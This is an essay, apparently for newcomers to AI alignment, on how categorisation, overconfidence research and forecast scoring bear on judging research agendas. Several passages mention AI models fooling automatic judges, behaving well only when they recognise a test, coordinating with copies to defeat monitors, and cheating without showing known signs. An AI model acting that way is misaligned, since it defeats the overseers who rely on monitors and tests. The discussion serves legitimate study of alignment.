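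Something similar could happen with AI control. A summary might compare it to a bank that guards against dishonest staff by requiring two signatures and checking the accounts. This conveys well why developers would restrict a model they don't fully trust. But a bank's employees are different people, so if one is dishonest, the colleague who countersigns is probably honest. Copies of one model may all behave the same way in the same situation, so having one check another could give much less protection. A reader who still thinks of the bank might not see this problem. Comparing the copies to cars built with the same brake fault would make it clearer, but would leave out the possibility that a model is actively trying to get round the checks.

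A course that gives each agenda its own week can also simplify the field, because readers may come to see the agendas as separate competitors. But interpretability might one day provide a better monitor for AI control, in which case progress on one would be a reason to think better of the other.

Spiro and colleagues proposed cognitive flexibility theory as a way to teach advanced material in ill-structured fields. Learners return to the same cases several times from different angles, represent each idea in more than one way, and learn concepts by applying them. The researchers report that people taught this way transferred what they had learned better than people who received the same content in a conventional arrangement. They were testing their own theory, so independent results would be more convincing. They also say that the extra complexity isn't worthwhile when a subject is simple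 or learners only need an introduction. By that standard, a six-week course is right to simplify, and the danger is in using the simplified version to decide which agenda deserves more effort.

### What a few weeks can change

In 1982 Schoenfeld and Herrmann reported on students who sorted mathematics problems before and after an intensive month-long course on problem solving. Before the course, the students grouped problems by the words and objects in them. Afterwards, they grouped them more as experts do, by the principles or methods needed for a solution. The same students did both sorts, so differences in ability between people can't explain the change, as they might when professors are compared with undergraduates.

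Many newcomers have spent about a month on alignment, but these students had spent their month on a course about solving problems. The study doesn't show whether reading about problem solving would have helped as much, because the students presumably learned from both the teaching and the practice. Mason and Singh describe another study, in which Keith found that physics students who explicitly used a general problem-solving strategy taught in their course formed more expert-like groups. This also suggests that using ideas helps more than just being introduced to them, but the number of students was fairly small.

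Being taught the right concepts is clearly not enough to recognise where they apply. The introductory classes in Mason and Singh's study had covered every concept in the problems, yet even the calculus students put about two thirds of the problems in groups that were not good. Lin and Singh describe two students who complained that an exam question on a free particle covered material their professor had never taught. He had taught the procedure with a different example, and they had not recognised it. A newcomer might likewise learn that a debate judge can prefer the more fluent speaker and not notice that people who rate a chatbot's answers can make the same mistake.

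Practice may do more than reading because someone solving a problem has to choose a principle, and a wrong choice usually leads to a wrong answer. A summary already names the principle, so the reader can go along with it without knowing when else it would apply. Running a small experiment, as the Harvard students did on their alignment course, restores some of that feedback. A student who trains a model against an automatic judge may see the model learn to get high scores without doing the task well, and may then start looking for the same failure elsewhere. Because such experiments use present models, practice may help newcomers recognise problems well before it improves their forecasts.

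Mason and Singh compare a student who can do expert-like things after one semester of mechanics to someone who has learned the alphabet and basic sentences of a foreign language. That person has learned something, but would need much longer to master the literature. A newcomer to AI alignment who can see after a few weeks that two research agendas share an assumption has made similar progress.

### Sorting eight alignment agendas

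The experiment most like sorting research agendas may be the one in *Causal Systems Categories* (2012), in which Rottman, Gentner and Goldwater asked college students to sort descriptions of real-world phenomena. The descriptions varied in subject, such as economics or biology, and in causal structure, such as a chain of causes or a feedback loop. Novices in the physical sciences sorted mainly by subject, while students with more training sorted mainly by causal structure. An alignment agenda also has an obvious subject, the technique it uses, and a less obvious structure, made up of its assumptions about how things will go wrong and the conditions that must hold for it to help.

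Six of the eight agendas below have come up already. The other two are adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it not to, and chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another model reads the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Sorted by technique, they might form four piles:

- **Training:** reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), debate and adversarial training
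- **Testing:** evaluations
- **Inspecting and monitoring:** mechanistic interpretability, chain-of-thought monitoring and AI control
- **Mathematics:** agent foundations

One can also sort the agendas by their assumptions about whether someone must be able to judge the model's outputs and where in the process the failure they address would arise.

| Agenda | Does someone have to judge the outputs? | Where the failure arises |
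|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Yes, without help | In what training rewards |
| Debate | Yes, with help from the debaters | In what training rewards |
| Adversarial training | Only well enough to recognise misbehaviour | In what the model learns from training |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Less, if researchers can read the model's goals | In what the model learns from training |
| Evaluations | Only well enough to score the tests | In training, but tests can reveal it before release |
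| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Less, if the written reasoning is honest | In training, but it shows while the model is in use |
| AI control | Only well enough to catch dangerous actions | Anywhere, since the aim is to limit the damage |
| Agent foundations | Not at this stage | Before training, in the lack of a theory of goals |

The expert splits the training pile and puts adversarial training with interpretability, because both deal with a model that has learned the wrong thing even though its training rewarded the right one. The expert also separates chain-of-thought monitoring from AI control in the monitoring pile. Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on a model's written reasoning being a fair account of what it is doing. AI control can use that reasoning, but its supporters would want a plan that still works if the reasoning is misleading.

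The second sort is more useful for judging how promising the agendas are, because it shows which ones a single piece of evidence would affect. If researchers found that models behave well whenever they recognise a test, that would weaken the case for both evaluations and adversarial training, which need misbehaviour to appear under test conditions. It would count much less against interpretability. If people were poor judges of advanced research even with the best arguments in front of them, RLHF and debate would both look less promising. A newcomer who favours those two agendas and sees them as separate chances of success may be relying on the same assumption for both.

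Sorting by technique is still sometimes useful. Wolf describes a study by de Jong and Ferguson-Hessler in which first-year students who did well in a physics course grouped facts by the type of problem they helped to solve, while lecturers grouped them under general laws. The students' grouping suited the problems they had to solve. Similarly, a programmer looking for a first project has good reason to group agendas by the skills each one requires.

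An experienced researcher could object to several entries in the table. Interpretability might also serve as a monitor while a model is in use, and developers could use debate to check a single important decision without training on the result. These are good reasons to put an agenda in two places, as the quantum mechanics professors often did with their problems. No validated expert sorting of alignment agendas exists. Nobody has shown that experienced researchers would agree on one, or that people who sort like them make better predictions, and it is an open question how far alignment has expertise that anyone can test. The exercise is therefore useful as a prompt for thought but not as a score. The number of piles also means little, since some people tend to make a few large piles and others many small ones.

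A sophisticated set of labels doesn't prove much either. Kortemeyer gave 60 of his own exam questions to GPT-5 Thinking, a language model from 2025, which sorted them by method of solution. A newcomer could get an equally respectable sort of the agendas from a current model in seconds and learn little from it. It makes more sense to do both sorts by hand and then ask an AI model for objections.

A mentor can learn more from a newcomer's reasons for the piles than from the piles themselves. One useful question is "What finding would make you think less of everything in this pile?" If the newcomer has put debate and RLHF together and says that both would suffer if people can't recognise a good answer, the pile is based on a weakness the two methods share. If the newcomer can only say that both are about oversight, they may have grouped them by a shared word, as the physics novice did with "energy".

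## Testing confidence against results

Someone who can name a finding that would make them think less of both debate and RLHF is close to making a prediction. Predictions have an advantage over ratings of one's own understanding because, once the results are known, anyone can count how many were right. Few newcomers keep such a count, so their confidence must be based on something else. Psychologists have studied how confidence changes in people who have just begun to learn something, and the results are more complicated than the popular idea that beginners think they know everything.

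### The beginner's bubble

Sanchez and Dunning (2018) ran six studies in *Overconfidence among beginners*. In four of them, people learned tasks such as diagnosing "zombie diseases" from physical symptoms. For each case, the learner saw several clues that each pointed only loosely to the answer, made a guess and found out whether it was right. Nobody has experience with zombie diseases, so everyone started as a beginner, and the researchers could compare confidence with accuracy from the first patient onwards.

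The complete beginners were not overconfident, but they became so after a little experience. Annie Duke, who writes about decision-making, gives figures on her website for one of the studies. At the start, people thought they were getting 50% of the diagnoses right and got 55%. After a little experience, they thought they were getting 73% right but were still getting under 60%. Sanchez and Dunning call this surge in confidence the "beginner's bubble".

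They traced the bubble to theories that people formed after only a few cases. Suppose the first three patients with glowing eyes all have the same disease. A learner may decide that glowing eyes always mean that disease and feel sure about every later patient who has them, although three cases are too few to show whether the sign is reliable. In the studies, later cases contradicted many of these early theories, and people refined them. Confidence levelled off for a time while accuracy kept improving slowly, and then confidence began to rise again.

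The other two studies looked for the same pattern in financial literacy. People's ratings of their own financial knowledge rose steeply with age in young adulthood, levelled off, and rose again in late adulthood, while their actual knowledge increased slowly and steadily throughout. The studies compared people of different ages, so some of the pattern may come from differences between generations. At least one of the zombie studies also seems to have been small, since Vice's *You Can Train Your Brain to Be Just Confident Enough* mentions forty participants.

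The zombie learners found out after each patient whether they were right, but people who read summaries of research agendas almost never find out. Without that feedback, a reader gets no early successes and so has less reason to feel skilful. But a reader who decides in the second week that all oversight research depends on the same trick also gets no results that could prove the theory wrong, so it could last much longer. Studies in which people only read, listened or watched are a better guide to which outcome is more likely.

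### Confidence without practice

In the first experiment of *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (Hong, Son and Kim, 2026), 86 undergraduates diagnosed patients with real diseases such as measles and meningitis. One group first studied a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes, another could consult the sheet throughout, and a third never saw it. Each patient's symptoms appeared in three stages. At each stage, the students chose one of four illnesses and rated their confidence from 25% to 100%.

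Nebel reports in *"Blips" of Knowledge Reduce Accuracy and Increase Confidence* that the students who had five minutes with the sheet were the least accurate and the most overconfident. They also felt less need for further information about the patients. Five minutes with a list of names and features is uncomfortably close to survey reading. But someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it, because it is odd that people did worse after five minutes with the sheet than without it, and the researchers registered their hypotheses only after collecting the data. The group that kept the sheet was taking an open-book test, so its results don't show that longer study would have helped.

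Reading more about the same subject may not help calibration either. Hong and colleagues describe a 1965 study in which Stuart Oskamp gave clinicians information about a single patient in stages. The clinicians' confidence in the diagnosis rose substantially at every stage, but their accuracy improved only modestly.

The research on real classes in *Learning More Than You Can Know* (Atir and Dunning, 2025) is probably the closest match to an introductory alignment course. Atir and Dunning asked students how familiar they were with finance terms, some of which were made up. Students who had taken an introductory finance class claimed to know more of the made-up terms than students from a control class. They were also more confident that they could answer questions about these terms, even with a reward at stake. A class on psychology and law had the same effect, and its students still claimed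 to know more made-up terms two years later.

Students choose their classes, so Atir and Dunning also ran two experiments that randomly assigned people to introductory training on GPS or on something else. The GPS group claimed more knowledge of invented GPS terms. They were also more confident about real material that the training didn't cover, even after the researchers controlled for test scores. This is partly because the training made people feel like experts, and partly because it gave them a rough outline of the subject into which an unknown term could fit. Someone who knows what a reward model is can easily think of a meaning for "lateral reward modelling", a phrase invented for this example, and then mistake the guess for a memory. A mentor could mix a few such phrases into a list of real terms and ask newcomers which ones they could explain.

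Just watching an expert can raise people's confidence in their own skill. In *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence*, Jordan, Zajac and colleagues (2022) asked people to imagine having to land a small plane with the pilot incapacitated. Some of them first watched a silent video of a landing, just under four minutes long and filmed from behind the pilots, whose hands were out of sight. A retired airline pilot called it "100% useless" as instruction. In the first experiment, 198 people rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were of landing without dying. Those who had watched the video averaged 38, and the others averaged 29. A pilot with 35 years' experience put the real chance of survival at 10 to 15%.

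In the second experiment, with 582 people, half first rated whether they could land without dying, and the video again raised their average rating, from 29 to 39. The others first rated whether they could land as well as a pilot could, and the video made no detectable difference to either of their ratings. Jordan and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but it suggests asking the more demanding question first. A newcomer might ask "Could I defend this view to someone who works on the agenda?" before "Does the agenda look promising?"

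Almost everyone in both experiments knew that landing a plane takes great expertise. Knowing that alignment is hard may not protect newcomers from overconfidence any better. Watching more doesn't seem to help much either. According to Chicago Booth, Michael Kardas and Ed O'Brien found that people who watched a tutorial repeatedly were more confident than people who watched it once, but no better at the skill.

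The order in which people meet the material also affects their confidence. In two experiments published in 2026, Cate, Jordan and Sanson had people guess the meanings of kanji, characters used in written Japanese. They first told everyone that many kanji look like what they mean. Some people started with the kanji that looked most like their meanings and ended with those that looked least like them, while others went in the opposite order. Those who started with the easy ones thought they had guessed better and were more confident that they could handle future situations that require kanji, such as understanding a recipe.

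Here people were judging their own ability, so this effect is different from trusting a claim more because the text was easy. Most courses start with easy material for good reasons, and some of BlueDot's participants chose the easiest readings first anyway. For a newcomer whose first two weeks went smoothly, how the hardest week went is probably a better guide to how they would cope with a research paper.

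### The middle of the scale

Joana Gonçalves-Sá and her colleagues measured overconfidence in surveys without asking anyone how confident they were. Their preprint, *A little knowledge is a dangerous thing* (Francisco, Lackner and Gonçalves-Sá, 2019), used 84,469 interviews conducted in 34 European countries between 1989 and 2005. Interviewers read out up to 13 statements about science, and people could answer "true", "false" or "don't know". Someone who knew exactly what they did and didn't know would say "don't know" rather than give a wrong answer, so the researchers treated wrong answers as a sign of overconfidence.

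In every country, "don't know" answers declined faster than correct answers increased as scores rose. Wrong answers were most common among people with middling scores. The published version, *Intermediate levels of scientific knowledge are associated with overconfidence and negative attitudes* (2023), used four large surveys from Europe and the United States over 30 years and reached the same conclusion. People with middling scores also had the least positive attitudes to science.

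Part of the peak in the middle would appear whatever people believed about themselves. Among people who know nothing, those who always answer "don't know" score zero and make no mistakes, while those who always guess get about half of the true-or-false questions right and land in the middle of the scale with many wrong answers. The middle group therefore mixes people who know about half the answers with people who tend to guess. People at the top can have few wrong answers because they got most of the questions right.

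To check their measure, the researchers ran a new survey with two direct measures of confidence and again found that confidence grew faster than knowledge, according to *With little knowledge comes great confidence* (2023), a press release from LIP, the Portuguese physics laboratory where Gonçalves-Sá works. The researchers also warn that the study does not show cause and effect, and that the measure may not work for other topics or where wrong answers carry a heavy penalty. Middling knowledge in these surveys means a middling score on general science questions, and nobody followed the same people as they learned.

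*Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* reports a similar rise in confidence among doctors answering questions about statistics. Those with fewer than two of 12 answers right had low confidence, but average confidence passed 50 on a 100-point scale at three right answers and reached 80 at seven. But Light and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues*, found that the strongest opponents of a scientific consensus knew the least about the subject and thought they knew the most. Alignment newcomers have no consensus to oppose, so the pattern among doctors is probably more relevant to them.

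A mentor can use this method in a quiz on summaries of research agendas by offering "don't know" as an answer and counting it separately from mistakes. If two newcomers each get eight of twelve questions right, they know the same amount, but one who got the other four wrong is more likely to pass on something false than one who answered "don't know" to them.

### The Dunning-Kruger effect

In the best-known research on overconfidence and skill, a 1999 paper, Justin Kruger and David Dunning gave college students tests of humour, logic and grammar and asked them to guess how well they had done compared with others. Nautilus' *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026), an interview with Dunning, reports that in some of the four studies the bottom quarter of scorers thought they had done better than around 60% of the others, but had beaten only around 10%. The top quarter often placed themselves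 too low, though by less.

Kruger and Dunning argued that people need much the same skill to judge a performance as to produce one. Someone who can't write a grammatical sentence will also have trouble noticing an ungrammatical one, so poor performers make more mistakes and miss more of them. Critics call this the dual-burden account.

Much of the pattern would appear without any such burden, because of regression to the mean. Suppose people's guesses about their rank correlate only .3 with their scores, at every level of skill. If scores follow a bell curve, the bottom quarter average about 1.27 standard deviations below the mean, which corresponds to the 10th percentile. If the guesses are as spread out as the scores, this group's predicted average guess is .3 × 1.27 = 0.38 standard deviations below the mean, which corresponds to the 35th percentile. The bottom quarter would then seem to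 overrate themselves by 25 percentile points, although they have no less insight into their rank than anyone else.

By the same calculation, the top quarter would place themselves at the 65th percentile and seem too modest by 25 points. The original results were lopsided, but people also tend to rate themselves above average. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022) note in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* that the average guess in the first 1999 study was around the 65th percentile, though the true average must be the 50th. Raising everyone's guess by that difference gives the last column below.

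| Group | True position | Guess with a correlation of .3 | The same, if everyone also rates themselves too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 10th percentile | 35th | 50th |
| Top quarter | 90th percentile | 65th | 78th |

The last column is lopsided in the same way as the real data, but it still leaves the bottom quarter about ten points below the 60th percentile in the interview. A correlation of about .1 would close that gap, but a real lack of insight might too, so the sums alone can't settle the dispute.

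*A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) attributes the effect partly to the limits of the scale. Someone at the bottom can't guess too low, so any error has to be an overestimate.

Several experiments have tried to separate the two explanations. McIntosh and Della Sala describe one from 2006 in which Katherine Burson and her colleagues made a quiz harder by demanding very precise answers. People then rated themselves pessimistically, and the worst performers were fairly accurate while the best greatly underrated themselves. Regression towards a low average easily explains this pattern, but the theory that unskilled people are worse at judging their own performance does not.

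McIntosh, Della Sala and colleagues had people point at dots that flashed on a touchscreen. Those who pointed less accurately were also worse at telling which of their attempts had hit. They overestimated their success more than others did, but not when the researchers gave them bigger dots so that everyone hit about half the time. Their poorer insight therefore did not cause the greater overestimation.

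Another problem is that the usual analysis uses the same test score both to pick out the low scorers and to work out how wrong their guesses were. Some people are in the bottom quarter partly because of bad luck on the day, so their guesses are less wrong than they look. *Skill and self-knowledge* avoided this by measuring skill on a separate set of trials. The pattern remained, with a correlation of −.57 between skill and the error in people's estimates of their rank, but hardly any of it came from differences in insight.

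In the *Nautilus* interview, Dunning replies to these criticisms that standard corrections for regression to the mean reduce the effect only a little. He also thinks that experiments separating skill from insight miss the point, since expertise improves both together outside the laboratory. Some other psychologists agree that statistics can't fully explain the effect. *Blocked Presentation Leads Participants to Overutilize Domain Familiarity as a Cue* describes the statistical accounts as "repeatedly debunked as exhaustive explanations". However, *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* did not find strong evidence of the effect in that domain.

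The critics seem to have the stronger argument about the cause, at least for simple tasks where they could measure insight directly. But the cause doesn't matter much for a newcomer. If people's guesses about their own rank are mostly noise, those who know least will overrate themselves on average, whether or not they have a special blind spot. So a newcomer's guess about how they compare with others carries little information, whether it is low or high.

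### The curve with a peak and a valley

Many websites illustrate the Dunning-Kruger effect with a curve on which, as competence grows, confidence rises sharply to a peak, often labelled "Mt. Stupid", then falls and slowly climbs again. McIntosh and Della Sala point out that this curve does not come from any data. The 1999 studies compared people with different scores at a single point in time and did not follow anyone as they learned.

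The beginner's bubble looks more like the popular curve, because Sanchez and Dunning followed learners over time and found an early surge in confidence. But confidence then levelled off instead of dropping into a valley of despair. The bubble also seems to conflict with the 1999 result, in which the people who knew least were the most overconfident. *The psychology of being a beginner* (2022) addresses this conflict by distinguishing beginners with a little experience from people who have learned nothing yet and have some insight into how bad they are. A student who fails a logic test has usually been reasoning for years, so belongs in the first group.

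Newcomers who know the popular curve may use it to interpret their own feelings. Someone who is discouraged after two months may conclude that they have passed the peak and are now wiser than the confident people around them, but no evidence supports that inference.

### Predicting before looking

It is easier to check people's confidence in particular claims than their general confidence in themselves. In *Thinking without knowing*, 115 people answered 20 questions about blackjack strategy and said how sure they were of each answer. On average, they were 78% confident but got 63% right. Only ten were underconfident. This comparison doesn't rank people against each other, so it avoids most of the dispute about the Dunning-Kruger effect.

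A newcomer can do the same with research results:

1. Find a question that has an answer, and write down a claim precise enough for someone else to tell whether it is true.
2. Write one reason why the claim might be false.
3. State a probability that it is true.
4. Look at the answer, and score the probability.

To test their confidence, readers have to write down a claim before they know the answer. In three experiments with 500 people in total, Sawa, Cremer and colleagues (2026, *'I would not have done that'*) found that within minutes people selectively forgot guesses that had turned out wrong, without noticing. They came to remember their past decisions as closer to what they would decide now. A reader who only thinks "I expected that" after seeing a result has learned nothing about their calibration.

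The second step follows Dunning's advice in the *Nautilus* interview to stop before an important decision and ask why one might be wrong. He compares this to doctors listing the other illnesses that would fit a patient's symptoms.

The usual way to score probabilities comes from weather forecasting, where Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950. Give each claim a 1 if it proved true and a 0 if it proved false, subtract that from the stated probability, square the difference, and average over all the claims. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. Suppose a newcomer makes ten predictions and six prove true:

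| Probabilities stated | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for every claim | (6 × .01 + 4 × .81) / 10 | .33 |
| 60% for every claim | (6 × .16 + 4 × .36) / 10 | .24 |
| 50% for every claim | 10 × .25 / 10 | .25 |
| 80% for five claims (four true), 40% for the other five (two true) | (4 × .04 + 1 × .64 + 2 × .36 + 3 × .16) / 10 | .20 |

The newcomer who said 90% did worse than someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time. If a forecaster gives the same probability p to every claim and a share q of the claims prove true, the score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². For the first row that is .24 + .09, and the .09 comes from overconfidence. Someone who always says 90% has to be right more than 70% of the time to beat someone who always says 50%.

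The forecaster in the second row is perfectly calibrated but scores barely better than ignorance, because they never said which claims were more likely than others. The forecaster in the last row did, and so scored better. Relative accuracy measures this same ability for texts, and a newcomer can have either this ability or good calibration without the other.

Ten predictions are enough to catch serious overconfidence but not the mild kind. If each prediction had a 90% chance of being true, six or fewer would prove true in only about one in 80 sets of ten. If each had a 70% chance, that result would occur about a third of the time, so someone who said 70% and got six right has no reason to change anything. These figures assume that the predictions are independent, which ten predictions about a single experiment are not, since one wrong assumption could make them all wrong.

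Tracking results may not eliminate overconfidence. APS's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* describes research in which Patrick Heck and his colleagues asked about 3,000 tournament chess players to rate their own ability. Chess players have precise public ratings that are updated after every tournament, yet on average they thought they were 89 points better than their ratings. By the standard formula, a player with an 89-point advantage would expect to score about 63% of the points against an opponent. In *Persistent Miscalibration for Low and High Achievers despite Practice Test Feedback*, biology students also remained miscalibrated after practice tests. But a newcomer who keeps a written record can correct for the error. If their 90% claims come true 60% of the time, they can read their own "90%" as "60%" until the record improves.

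### What a newcomer to alignment can predict

Newcomers can test their confidence most easily by predicting the result of an experiment that someone has already run. They read what the researchers tested and how, stop before the results, and write down a prediction with a probability, such as "Judges who see a debate will be right at least five percentage points more often than judges who get advice from one model: 65%." The threshold matters because "debate will help" could be true even if the difference were too small to care about.

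A title such as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reveals the result, and abstracts nearly always do, so it works better if a mentor or another newcomer picks the papers and copies out the methods. Researchers also tend to publish when their method works, so a newcomer could score well just by predicting success every time. To find out whether their knowledge of alignment improves their predictions, they can compare their score with that of a simple rule, such as always giving the new method an 80% chance of beating the old one. Including some papers that report failures would make the test fairer.

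A newcomer can also predict how a researcher would answer a question that the reading did not cover. After reading about AI control, for example, they might write down what someone who works on it would say about using a second copy of the same model as a monitor. They can then ask the researcher or look for a discussion of the question. If they ask, the two should agree beforehand on what would count as a match. This tests whether the newcomer understands the agenda well enough to reason from it, but not whether the agenda is right, since the researcher may be mistaken.

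Newcomers can also make predictions about small experiments they run themselves. This third source of predictions is probably the best, because no published title can give away the results. A student about to train a model against an automatic judge can first write down whether they expect the model to learn to fool it.

It helps to record the reason for a prediction next to its probability, because people can be right for the wrong reason. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* describes how Isaac Newton, in the 1690s, correctly calculated which of three outcomes with dice was the most probable. But his verbal explanation was wrong, and would have led to wrong answers for slightly different versions of the problem. Similarly, a newcomer might predict that debate will help because lies are hard to defend. If debate helped only because the debaters could quote a text that the judge had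 not seen, the newcomer's Brier score would improve even though the reasoning was wrong.

Many opinions about research agendas cannot be tested this way. No result in the next few months will show whether debate can keep a model honest when it is far more capable than its judges, or whether a mathematical theory of goals is necessary. It is even harder to test whether one agenda deserves more effort than another, because nobody will see what would have happened if the effort had gone elsewhere.

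The best a newcomer can do with such an opinion is to separate out the claims that results could settle. The view that AI control is the most promising agenda might depend on three claims: that monitors catch most of the harmful actions in present tests, that present models seldom manage to coordinate with copies of themselves, and that neither will change much as models improve. Experiments can test the first two, and a newcomer could make a dozen predictions about them in an afternoon. Accurate predictions would be some reason to trust the newcomer's reading of the evidence on present models, but much weaker support for 90% confidence in the third claim, because none of their predictions about it have been tested.

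## Judging how far expert opinion is a better guide

A newcomer who can't test an opinion about AI control can ask someone more experienced. When psychologists gave experts and beginners some of the same tests, the experts got more answers right but were not much better at telling when they were wrong.

### How well experts know their own limits

*Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* (Han and Dunning, 2024) compared experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Participants answered questions about the field and rated their confidence in each answer. *‘Trust Me, I'm an Expert’* (Dinerstein, 2024) quotes a few of the questions, including whether a result of p = 0.03 means that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true. It doesn't, because p is the chance of getting data at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. People who use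 statistics at work often make this mistake.

The experts were less overconfident overall and surer of their correct answers. But when they were wrong, they were at least as confident as the non-experts. A summary by the John Templeton Foundation, which funded the work, adds that the experts' lower overconfidence could come simply from getting more answers right. Some invented figures show how this can happen:

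| | Expert | Non-expert |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 80 | 55 |
| Average confidence when right | 90% | 70% |
| Average confidence when wrong | 85% | 65% |
| Average confidence overall | 89% | 68% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 13 points |

If these two people disagree, the expert is more likely to be right. But the expert sounds almost as sure of the 20 wrong answers as of the 80 right ones, so a listener gets little warning of the mistakes.

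Han and Dunning also used a measure called Murphy's resolution, which shows whether someone's more confident answers are right more often. It is the average squared difference between the share of right answers at each level of stated confidence and the overall share, weighted by the number of answers at each level. For example, an expert might get 80% right overall and be 95% sure of half the answers and 75% sure of the rest. If 84% of the first half and 76% of the second are right, the resolution is .04², or .0016. If the shares are 100% and 60%, it is .2², or .04. In the first case, a claim the expert is 95% sure of is only slightly more likely to be true than one the expert is 75% sure of. Han and Dunning's experts had low resolution, much like the non-experts.

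Dinerstein, a physician criticising experts' conduct during the pandemic, reports that once the researchers allowed for how hard the questions were, the experts' better calibration disappeared and they were more overconfident than the non-experts. People tend to be more overconfident on hard questions, and experts find fewer questions hard. The open questions in alignment are hard for everyone, so experienced researchers may have little advantage in calibration there.

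Experts are better than novices at recognising that they have never heard of something. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, combined 17 of their own studies of whether people claim to know terms that don't exist. The more people knew about a subject, the fewer invented terms they claimed to know. People who saw themselves as experts claimed to know more of these terms, and real knowledge helped these people most. Comparisons of experts and novices in medicine and developmental psychology, and an experiment that manipulated expertise, also suggested that expertise protects against overclaiming, though the researchers call the protection modest. People who knew less tended to think harder about each term, which may have led them to find it familiar.

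These findings come from a different kind of test than Han and Dunning's, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Someone who knows a field's vocabulary well can notice that an invented term isn't part of it, but nothing similar alerts someone who has learned the wrong meaning of p, because the wrong answer comes to mind as easily as a right one. Expertise may therefore help people recognise what they have never learned, but help much less with noticing what they have learned wrongly. An experienced alignment researcher would probably reject an invented phrase like "lateral reward modelling", yet could still be very sure of a mistaken belief about how models behave in training. Newcomers who finish a course feeling like experts have a different problem, because feeling like an expert increases overclaiming and they have little of the knowledge that reduces it.

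Modesty is a poor way to recognise an expert. In *Experts’ and Novices’ Perception of Ignorance and Knowledge in Different Research Disciplines*, the researchers expected experts in history, medicine, physics and psychology to feel more ignorant than novices, in line with the saying that the more you know, the more you realise you don't know. Instead, the experts rated their own knowledge higher than the novices rated theirs, which was reasonable because they presumably did know more.

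Experts also forget, and Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil found that they overrate their ability to explain what they once studied. In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Keil, Richard Shiffrin and Stephen Stigler give the example of a scientist who understood regression to the mean at university but fails to recognise it in a study twenty years later. They add that scientists often come to remember little more than the conclusion of their own published work. A researcher who worked on debate years ago and now works on evaluations may therefore be a less reliable source on debate than the researcher or a newcomer assumes.

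### When experience improves judgement

Calibration varies widely between professions. *How Well Do COP22 Attendees Understand Graphs on Climate Change Health Impacts* cites earlier research in which meteorologists and bridge players were well calibrated, while physicians and lawyers were not. One likely reason is that some professions get faster and more reliable feedback. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, while a lawyer who gives a client the same odds of winning may wait a year for the verdict, or never get one because the case settles.

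Psychologists who studied errors in judgement used to be sceptical of experts, while Gary Klein and others in naturalistic decision making had a higher opinion of experts' abilities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, write that since the 1990s the two sides have come to agree that expertise emerges only under certain conditions. In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a leading sceptic, set out two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those regularities from feedback.

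Gruning and Krueger describe a similar distinction made by Robin Hogarth. In a "kind" environment, feedback is quick and accurate, and more confident people tend to be more accurate. In a "wicked" environment, feedback is noisy and may be late or hard to get, and confidence does not predict accuracy.

Alignment has questions of both sorts, and they roughly follow the four kinds of opinion that a newcomer may bring home from a course:

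| Opinion | How experts can find out whether they were right |
|---|---|
| What an agenda proposes | By checking papers or asking the people who work on it |
| Whether its argument holds together | Often, when a colleague finds a flaw or a proof settles the point |
| Whether it will work | By experiment for present models, but not yet for much more capable ones |
| Whether it deserves more effort than a rival | Almost never, because nobody sees what the other choice would have led to |

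An experienced researcher's account of what an agenda proposes is usually more reliable than a newcomer's, particularly if the researcher works on that agenda. Experience should also help in judging arguments. For example, people who have worked on debate know about the obfuscated argument problem, while a newcomer who has read one summary may have no reason to suspect it.

It is harder to judge how far to trust experts on whether an agenda will work. Some failures are easy to measure, and researchers who study them can learn quickly. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated methods had reduced ten measurable failures in small models, and that the best of these methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. On questions like these, a newcomer can look at which method tests better instead of choosing between experts' opinions. The result also shows that experienced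 people's ideas are not always the best available, even where feedback is quick. However, the automated methods may not do as well on failures that nobody knows how to measure.

Quick feedback on present models may not be enough for forecasts about later ones, because the first condition can also fail if the environment changes. A researcher might learn from hundreds of experiments which signs indicate that a model is cheating, but a more capable model might then cheat without showing those signs.

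Neither condition holds for judgments about whether one agenda deserves more effort than another. Experienced researchers are still worth asking for relevant facts, such as how many people work on each agenda, what the experiments cost and which approaches others have abandoned. Their overall verdict deserves less trust, because no one has had the chance to learn from a long series of such verdicts and their results.

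### How often alignment researchers agree

Experts' opinions can be compared with each other even when nobody can check them against results. The most direct evidence comes from Baig and colleagues, who had ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety score 135 safety proposals. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing it with one of the other three.

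Baig and colleagues used the clearest of these judgements to build a test for AI models. They kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. To estimate how well people would do on the test, they took scores for the same proposals from researchers who had not discussed them with the first researcher. Excluding ties, those scores matched the first researcher's ordering 77% of the time.

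The 77% therefore measures how often colleagues' scores match one confident researcher's clear preference. It doesn't measure how often researchers are right, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. It also doesn't apply to ordinary pairs of proposals, on which agreement before discussion was only 53%.

Low agreement limits how accurate experts can be. If one proposal in each pair is better, then whenever two researchers disagree about which it is, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 47 of 100 pairs, they make at least 47 mistakes between them, so they can average at most 76.5 correct judgements each. With 23 disagreements, the limit rises to 88.5. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since people who agree can both be wrong.

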